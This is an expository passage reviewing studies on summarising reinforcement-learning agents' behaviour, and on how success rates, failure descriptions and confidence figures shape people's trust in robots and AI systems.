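Even a well-trained policy can have misleading Q-values for actions it never takes. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, found this when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man. The earlier version of the game had at most four moves in any state, but this one has nine, some of which often do the same thing, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents clearly neglected certain actions, so their Q-values for those actions were based on little experience. A low value could mean either that an action was disastrous or that the agent had hardly tried it.

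Huber and colleagues therefore measured a state's importance as the gap in Q-value between the best action and the second best. This rule can miss important states. If a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man and two of the nine moves lead to safety, the best and second-best Q-values will be almost equal, so the state scores near zero even if the other seven moves are fatal. This is more likely when moves overlap, because two of them can produce the same escape. No formula works for every policy, so anyone making a summary should check that the selected states make sense to someone who knows the task.

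### Important states or likely ones

Huber and colleagues used their new formula to test whether people judge agents better after seeing important states or likely ones. One of their three agents earned the normal points, one earned rewards only for power pellets, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants each saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries or clips from random moments of play, in which common states are the most likely to appear. Half of each group also saw a green heat map over the video marking the parts of the screen that had most influenced the agent's choice.

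People then chose the better player from each pair of agents. The table shows the average number of correct choices out of three, with the heat-map groups' results converted from percentages.

| Clips | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| Important states | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Without heat maps, people who saw clips of important states scored significantly higher than people who saw clips of likely states (p = 0.014 on a one-sided test). The effect size was 0.3, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the viewer of important states would be 30 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower one. Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices on average, so people who saw likely states did little better than chance. With heat maps, the difference was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.18).

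The choice of states had a larger effect when people had to work out what each agent was trying to do. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. People who saw important states scored 2.5 on average, while those who saw likely states scored 1.5. Among people who also saw heat maps, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73.

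The heat maps themselves had little effect, and most people never mentioned them when they explained their answers. In pilot tests, when an agent had not yet learned what to look at, the green was spread over much of the screen. Some people thought such an agent must be good because it seemed to be considering more information.

Huber and colleagues describe the choice between agents as a measure of appropriate trust, but someone can pick the better of two agents and still overtrust both. Neither of the Pac-Man studies asked people to estimate how often an agent fails. Showing people important states would probably make their estimates worse, because such states are far more common in a summary than in use. A poor estimate may not matter to someone choosing between two self-driving cars, but someone deciding whether to read a book while her car drives needs to know how often it fails.

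Huber and colleagues' results also leave open whether a different kind of annotation would help more than heat maps. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added bars that show how much of each action's Q-value comes from each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c.

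For our car, braking at a crossing might have a value of 90, from an expected 95 points for safety minus 5 for the delay. People in two studies, one with Pac-Man and one with simulated cars on a highway, had to identify agents' top priorities. Showing the parts of an action's value as bars helped more than choosing better states did. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars helped further when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

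Bars of this kind could reveal a mistake that video doesn't show. If the bars show as many expected safety points for speeding up at a crossing as for braking, a viewer can see that something is wrong before any accident. But the summary has to include the crossing, and HIGHLIGHTS would be unlikely to select it for that car. Engineers also have to train the policy with separate rewards from the start.

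### Showing where two policies differ

Summarizing two policies separately can make them look the same. Two good driving policies will probably both treat a child running into the road as an important moment, and both will brake. If their summaries show only such moments, a buyer won't learn that one of them follows lorries too closely. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) therefore selects states in which two agents would act differently.

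One algorithm lets one agent play a game and checks, at every step, what a second agent would do. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it ends up. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first agent. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because each leads the game into different situations.

Many disagreements don't matter. One car may overtake a lorry on the left and another on the right, and ten seconds later both are in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by how far apart in value the two agents end up:

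importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the last states that the two agents reach, and V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is. Each agent's estimates run from 0 to 1, so that the two count equally.

Comparing two policies can reveal a danger that only one of them accounts for. Suppose a careful car stops for a train, and a careless one, whose policy doesn't account for trains, drives onto the track. The careful car's policy assigns a value of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to being on the track, while the careless car's policy assigns 0.7 and 0.8. The totals are 1.6 for stopping and 0.9 for driving on, so the disagreement scores the difference, 0.7 out of a possible 2, and may well enter the summary. The careless car's own HIGHLIGHTS summary would probably omit the crossing. But if neither policy accounts for trains, both cars will drive on, and the summary of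 disagreements won't include the crossing.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. Another averaged 55,000 because it could not see approaching cars well, and a third averaged 50,000 because it had only half as much training. Seventy-four people watched either disagreements or separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries, then chose the agent they thought was better from each pair.

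Participants who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs (p < 0.0001 for the two pairs that included the best agent, p = 0.018 for the other). Many who saw separate summaries thought the best agent was indecisive. The researchers attribute this to one of its five clips, in which the frog seems to hop aimlessly between logs. The two groups were again about equally confident in their answers.

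A second experiment shows how much a set of five clips still depends on chance. Forty-five people judged which of two simulated cars had more of some trait, such as keeping its distance from others. Disagreement clips led to better judgments than HIGHLIGHTS clips in one comparison (p = 0.014), but mainly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane. For one question about another pair, disagreement clips led to worse judgments, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In the disagreement clips, the car that was supposed to keep its distance had an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate.

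Robots that move freely need a different method, because two of them almost never choose exactly the same speed and direction, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, used a program to search for situations in which two robots behave differently. Their simulated robots had to cross a crowd of ten people without touching anyone. The program controlled the crowd and received one reward when the robots' movements differed and another when they finished far apart. The second reward is necessary because two robots that keep swerving in opposite directions can still end up side by side.

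Forty people judged three robots from different stages of training. The comparison clips came from random crowds, similar to what someone would see by watching the robots for a while.

| Task | Random crowds | Searched crowds | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 54% | 95% | 50% |
| Rank all three robots | 30% | 65% | 17% |

The difference between 54% and 95% comes from 120 choices with each kind of clip and is one of the largest effects in this research. People found random clips least useful for telling good robots apart. With random clips, about 80% agreed that the two robots they had ranked lowest were easy to distinguish, but only 35% said so of the two they had ranked highest. With searched crowds, about 80% found the top two easy to distinguish.

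Casual observation becomes less useful for choosing between two robots as they improve, because their policies differ in fewer situations. If the policies differ in 10% of situations, six random clips have a 47% chance of including at least one of those situations. If they differ in only 1%, the chance is 6%.

Searching for the biggest difference can also mislead viewers. Suppose one robot does slightly better in 95% of crowds, but the other does much better in the remaining 5%. The search will find a crowd from the 5%, and viewers will choose the second robot. That could be sensible if the 5% includes all the collisions, but not if real crowds never move that way. Viewers can't see from the clip how often such a crowd occurs, so they can't know which case applies. In Du and colleagues' experiment, people were usually right because the robots' overall ranking mostly matched what the clips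 showed.

### Choosing examples for the way people learn

All these methods select states that matter or that differ. Another approach is to select the states that best help a viewer predict what the policy does everywhere else. This requires an assumption about how viewers generalise, and Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compare two such assumptions in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. A viewer may expect the policy to act as it did in the most similar state she has seen, which is a form of *imitation learning*. Or she may infer the policy's goal and then predict the actions that would achieve it, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

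The two kinds of viewer need different examples. Someone who copies needs a wide range of situations, so that any new one will resemble something she has seen. Someone who infers goals learns more from trade-offs. If a car brakes hard for a dog but drives over a plastic bag, she learns something about what the car is trying to avoid.

Formally, the summary is the set T of k examples that maximises

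ρ(π̂(T, M), π),

where π is the real policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a learner of type M would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are. Programs that learned in these ways depended heavily on getting the right summary. In a simple grid world, they predicted 78% to 100% of the test actions correctly from a summary made for their own way of learning, but only 11% to 22% from one made for the other.

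Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people on two tasks. In the first, an agent chose one of four treatments for patients with HIV, based on six blood measurements. They disguised the names of the disease and drugs so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Participants saw 12 examples of the agent's decisions and predicted nine others. In their written explanations, 78% described copying from similar cases. Participants given examples chosen for copying were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for those given examples chosen for inferring goals (p < 0.001). Guessing would give 25%.

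In the second task, an agent moved over coloured tiles, liking some and avoiding others. The choice of examples made no difference here, with 38% and 37% correct. Only 15% of people described copying and 27% described working out the agent's goals, while the other explanations were too vague to classify. People who described working out goals got 66% correct, against 27% for those who described copying, but they may simply have been more attentive or better at puzzles.

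Matching the summary to the viewer helped in one of the two tasks, and even the better group in the HIV task got more than half of its predictions wrong. No participants saw random examples, so we can't tell from the study whether either method is better than random selection. The results suggest that the best states to show depend on how well people understand the task. Drivers know what a car is trying to do, so they may learn most from seeing trade-offs, while someone who doesn't know why a medical program prefers one drug may need many typical cases.

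A later experiment had some people correct wrong examples as well as view correct ones. Schoolteachers sometimes ask pupils to explain the error in a faulty solution, and there is evidence that this helps pupils remember the lesson. Narayan tried the idea with simulated robots in a thesis written in 2025 and posted in August 2026. In one task, a taxi on a small grid had to deliver a package while avoiding mud. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of the robots' behaviour, then answered practice questions in one of three forms. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong paths were common errors from an earlier study that used the same lessons.

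Participants took one test immediately and, if they came back, another 24 to 36 hours later. The form of practice made no significant difference on either test (p = 0.53 and p = 0.87 for the number of correct paths). Between the two tests, the groups that had explained their answers or corrected errors improved slightly, while the other group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), and only 30 people returned for the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40. The thesis supports one of Lage and colleagues' findings. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, the 15 who mostly reasoned about the robot's goals generally predicted its behaviour better than the rest.

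### Summaries in words

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model describe it for them. A simple program described in words everything an agent saw and did in 50 games, and GPT-4 Turbo turned this log into a short text. For an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, a range that viewers can't learn from a handful of clips.

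Six researchers in reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's text covered 81% of the points they made. The researchers also reviewed the model's points and gave them an average score of 82%, counting those they partly accepted as half. One of the points they all rejected was that an agent often checked for walls. A reader who had not watched the agent could not tell that this was wrong.

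In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred a text summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary as a way of understanding an agent. Participants also rated the text higher on every scale, including accuracy and completeness. To test whether text helped people recognise an agent, the researchers gave participants one of the two summaries and asked which of three videos showed the same agent. Both groups did about equally well, whether the agent was competent, short-sighted or moving at random (p = 0.31, 0.39 and 0.41). For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident than those who watched the video summary (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

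People may prefer text partly because it seems to explain the agent's behavior. One participant liked that the text gave the reason for the agent's odd turns. But the model had only a log of what the agent saw, did and earned, so any reason it gave was a guess. A passenger who reads that a car slows at crossings to check for trains may trust it more than one who only sees it slow down, even if the car is reacting to bumps in the road.

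Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, and they can read much longer logs. Longer logs matter because the text can describe only what happened in the log, and a log of 50 games will often leave out something an agent does in one game in 100.

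## Can success rates and stated limits make up for what people have not seen?

A manufacturer that has tested its car at thousands of railway crossings could tell a passenger how often it stopped. That figure can reflect failures too rare for her to see herself. It might also make her less likely to neglect rare events, since people in the gambling experiments gave rare losses more weight when they read the odds than when they learned from trying. But the figure helps only if she uses it and the tested crossings were like hers.

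### What helps people predict a household robot

Sheidlower and colleagues tested how people use such figures with robot arms doing kitchen jobs, such as lifting the lid off a pan or pushing down a toaster lever. They took real results for 16 tasks from published evaluations and recruited 112 people online, 101 of whom they included in the analysis. For each task, participants saw a request, a photograph of the robot before it started, and up to four kinds of information. These are the four for a request to move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door:

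| Kind of information | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot estimates that it can do this one time in five |
| Estimated failure case | It may try to pick up something other than the tea |
| Past success rate on a similar task | It has put a can of soup in the refrigerator four times in five |
| Past failure case on a similar task | It grasped the can, then stopped |

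Participants saw all 16 combinations of information, from none to all four kinds. After rating the robot, they watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the video at random, with the chance of success set to the robot's recorded success rate. The "estimates" presented as the robot's own forecasts were also its recorded results for the requested task, so they were more accurate than a real robot's forecasts are likely to be.

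People trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, and the rate explained about a quarter of the variation in their trust. Each kind of information also made them feel better equipped to judge the robot. But only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and they were still right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate, if they had always predicted success, and 76% of the time if they had predicted success whenever the estimate was above 50%.

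Part of this shortfall probably comes from how the researchers measured predictions. They inferred them from people's stated confidence rather than asking directly whether the robot would succeed. Anyone who agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed was counted as predicting success, and anyone who disagreed or was neutral was counted as predicting failure. A person who read "70%" and ticked "neutral" may have understood the number. If everyone had agreed only when the estimate was at least 80%, they would have scored 67%. The result is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand success rates, but it shows that feeling well informed is a poor sign that someone can predict whether a robot will succeed.

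Success rates on similar tasks are a clearer example of information that seems useful but predicts poorly. More participants considered a similar task's success rate useful (84%) than the estimate (79%). Yet someone who predicted success whenever the similar task's rate was above 50% would have been right only 49% of the time. Three members of the laboratory had matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require. They paired the soup with the tea, for example, but the robot moved the soup in four out of five attempts and the tea in only one out of five. Across all 16 pairs, the two success rates had a correlation of about −0.5, so a robot that was good at one task tended to be bad at its match.

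This is not a reason for users to expect the opposite of what they read, because the pairs overlap and 11 of the 16 success rates come from only five attempts. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%, so the soup and the tea could be equally hard. Nineteen participants sensibly said that the value of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, but they had no good way to judge which tasks were similar for the robot.

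### Why people also ask how a robot fails

A success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. In Sheidlower and colleagues' data, the robot succeeded 80% of the time both at putting away the soup and at moving a pot from the stove to the sink. When it failed with the soup, it stopped while holding the can, but when it failed with the pot, it couldn't get a grip and pushed the pot around the stove towards the edge. An owner who knows how the robot fails at each task can leave the kitchen while it puts away the soup and stand beside the stove while it moves the pot.

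Most participants considered failure cases useful (63% for estimated cases and 71% for past ones), though more considered success rates useful. Several also wanted to know how bad a failure could be and whether the robot could recover from it. The researchers asked similar questions of 14 people who watched a real robot arm in a university lobby. One worried about a can landing on their ceramic floor, and another wanted to know if a failure would damage anything or harm anyone. Failure cases didn't significantly improve predictions of success, but they are more relevant to deciding how closely to supervise the robot.

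The descriptions covered only the most likely failure, and Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers also report the worst ones. A developer can't count on finding those in a handful of attempts. The robot wiped a cutting board successfully in all five attempts, so there was no failure to describe, but by the clean-record bound it could still fail up to 45% of the time.

### Warning people before they start

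Developers can also tell people in advance what a system cannot do. The drivers on the Volvo test track had learned that the car might not react to objects in its lane, but more than a quarter still hit one. Perhaps a demonstration would have worked better than a warning in words.

Ventura and colleagues tried this with their AI system for skin lesions. For each image, the system gave a melanoma score, a map of the areas that had influenced it, and a reliability score, which was low if the image was unlike those it had trained on. Before judging 15 cases, the 418 participants got one of five introductions:

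- no examples
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two in which it was unconfident
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result, even though the lesion was the same.

The researchers expected the demonstration to produce the best-calibrated trust. People who saw it trusted the individual assessments more than people who saw no examples (73 versus 67 out of 100) and estimated the system's accuracy to be higher (about 75% versus 69%). Whether this made them better calibrated depended on which measure of the system's performance the researchers compared their trust with.

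The group that saw both kinds of example but no demonstration did not differ significantly from the group that saw the demonstration, so the demonstration itself may not have caused the difference. Perhaps people trust a system more when its makers seem open about it, though the experiment did not test this. Showing people a serious weakness did not make them noticeably more cautious.

The difference remained in people's average ratings across the 15 cases after the researchers controlled for factors such as a general readiness to trust AI. In a later questionnaire about the system as a whole, it disappeared once they applied the same controls. Calibration did not improve with experience, and it could hardly have done so, because participants never learned which assessments were correct.

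The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings were, and the introduction they heard beforehand explained another 3%. Part of that 31% may only reflect the different benchmark for each set. The set and the introduction had similar, modest effects on the trust ratings themselves, explaining 6.4% and another 5.4% of the variation.

### Learning what a confidence figure means

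An AI system can also state how confident it is in each case. Unlike a single success rate, these figures can help people judge when to trust the system, as resolution requires. But many AI systems are overconfident, so users may have to work out for themselves what "80% sure" means.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn from feedback how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

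| The AI was usually right when its confidence was | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% (standard) | 62% | 86% |
| above about 75% (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| above about 25% (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| below 50% (reversed) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard relationship. The reversed relationship was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

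To explain the difference, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how each person translates the stated confidence c into a belief v that the answer is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. Both were positive at the start, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%.

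In the overconfident group, b fell and w rose. By the model's average estimates, people in this group initially took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right, and a stated 80% to mean slightly over 80%. By the end, they took them to mean about 32% and 88%. The AI was right about 1% of the time when it stated 60% and 95% of the time when it stated 80%, so people had learned which answers to reject but still overestimated the AI's accuracy at 60%.

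We can use b and w to tell apart two faults that look the same in an average trust rating. Someone whose b is too high overtrusts the AI at every level of confidence. Someone whose w is close to zero trusts it equally whatever its confidence, as Ana trusts her car equally on ordinary road and at crossings. The people who failed to learn the reversed relationship ended with w near zero. They had stopped believing the confidence figure but had not learned to trust the AI less when the figure was higher. Their baseline trust, b, changed about as fast as other people's, but their w hardly changed when the AI made a mistake.

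These people had unusually good conditions for learning. They saw about 25 errors in a session that typically took nine minutes, and they got feedback after every trial. A passenger whose car runs policy B, which fails in 0.5% of states, would have to watch about 5,000 states to see 25 failures. She would see far fewer failures at crossings, where she most needs to know how reliable the car's confidence is.

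### Which situations does the number describe?

A published success rate summarizes how a robot performed in the situations where testers ran it. Their sample can be much larger than the user's own, but it misleads her in the same way if its mix of situations differs from the mix she will encounter.

Take the car that acts correctly in 98% of ordinary states and 68% of crossings. Its makers tested it with one crossing in every ten states and reported a success rate of 95%. For a driver whose route has three crossings in every ten states, the rate is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 68%, or 89%. Even if she knew this, she could not tell from it where to take over. If the makers published the two rates separately, she could calculate the average for her own route and would also know to watch at crossings. Viewers in the Pong experiment who read only that the policy won in 95% of cases likewise could not use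 that figure to distinguish one scene from another.

Separate rates require more testing, since each needs enough trials of its own. Someone also has to think of the right categories. A maker that never tests crossings in heavy rain can't report a rate for them, and a buyer may think a table with 20 other rows is complete.

The success rates in the kitchen experiment came from a few robots in particular laboratories. The videos used for participants' predictions came from the same evaluations, so the rates applied to the conditions in the videos. They may not apply as well in an owner's kitchen, where the toaster may have a stiffer lever or stand in a darker corner. One participant asked how the robot had done in other settings and how it coped with unexpected obstacles, which the rates did not show.

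A confidence figure has the same limitation, because a system whose confidence matches its accuracy on one kind of case may be badly overconfident on another. The reliability score in Ventura and colleagues' experiment was meant to warn people of this. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was 11. The system had seen few images like that one, so a user should give the 98 much less weight.

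### When the stated figure and the record disagree

Users who have both a published success rate and their own experience have to decide which to believe. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave people both in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a program's answer and could switch to it. Some had read that the program was right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test, and others had read no figure. After 20 cases, everyone learned that the program had been right in 80% of them, then judged 20 more.

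The program's answers were identical for everyone, so only its stated accuracy could make the groups behave differently. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the program's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. Even people who had read that the program was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more often after learning that it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the program with themselves, since the feedback also gave their own score and only 3.4% of people had done at least as well as the program.

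In a second experiment, the stated figure was 60% or 90%, and the program's record was poor (55%) or perfect. After the poor record, the stated figure had no detectable effect on whether people followed the program, but after the perfect record, they still followed it more if they had read "90%".

People should rely less on a stated success rate when it makes the record they observe very unlikely. A program that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20. Someone who sees that record should conclude that the present cases differ from those in the earlier test, and go by the record. The same program would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so someone who sees 16 out of 20 should still give the stated figure some weight. People's behaviour fits both of these conclusions. But a 60% program would get all 20 right in only about one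 of every 27,000 sets, so people who saw a perfect record should have discarded the stated 60%, and they did not fully do so.

A third experiment, with 1,042 people, shows that a short record can mislead people. The program was right in 80% of the last 20 cases regardless of its record on the first 20, but people followed it more if it had done better on the first 20. When the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they kept some influence even after a poor record.

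Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 1,224 people and added a confidence figure for each answer. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each kind of information changed people's responses after the feedback.

| Comparison | Belief that an answer was right | Switching to the program's answer | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 95% rather than 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
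| Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| High rather than low confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The two records differ by 40 points and the stated figures by 30, but that 10-point difference is too small to explain why the record had about four times the effect on switching. The confidence figures changed what people said they believed but not what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people anchored on these figures because both the program's confidence and people's belief were numbers between 0 and 1. Li and Steyvers' participants used confidence figures much better, probably because they found out after every answer whether it was right, while people in the speed-dating experiments learned only the total.

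That also limits what these experiments show about experience. Participants read a score for 20 recent cases and compared it with a score from an earlier test, so both kinds of evidence were numbers. They didn't see the program fail in particular cases, and watching a robot drop a glass could well have a stronger effect than reading "19 out of 20".

People can also resist a false accuracy figure when they have some way to judge the answers themselves. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants had help from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. They agreed more with the better AI even when they were told it was only 60% accurate. But when they were told its true accuracy of 90%, they still got only 65% of their answers right, although they could have got about 90% right by always accepting its advice. They severely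 undertrusted the AI even with an accurate figure, at least as measured by reliance.

Both a person's own experience and a published success rate can become out of date. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people worked with automation whose reliability changed during the experiment. Their trust depended on how reliable it was at the start and did not follow the later changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. Similarly, if a software update changes a robot's policy, its owner may keep judging the robot by how it behaved in its first weeks. A success rate for the old version won't correct her, so the maker would have to test the new version and publish the result.
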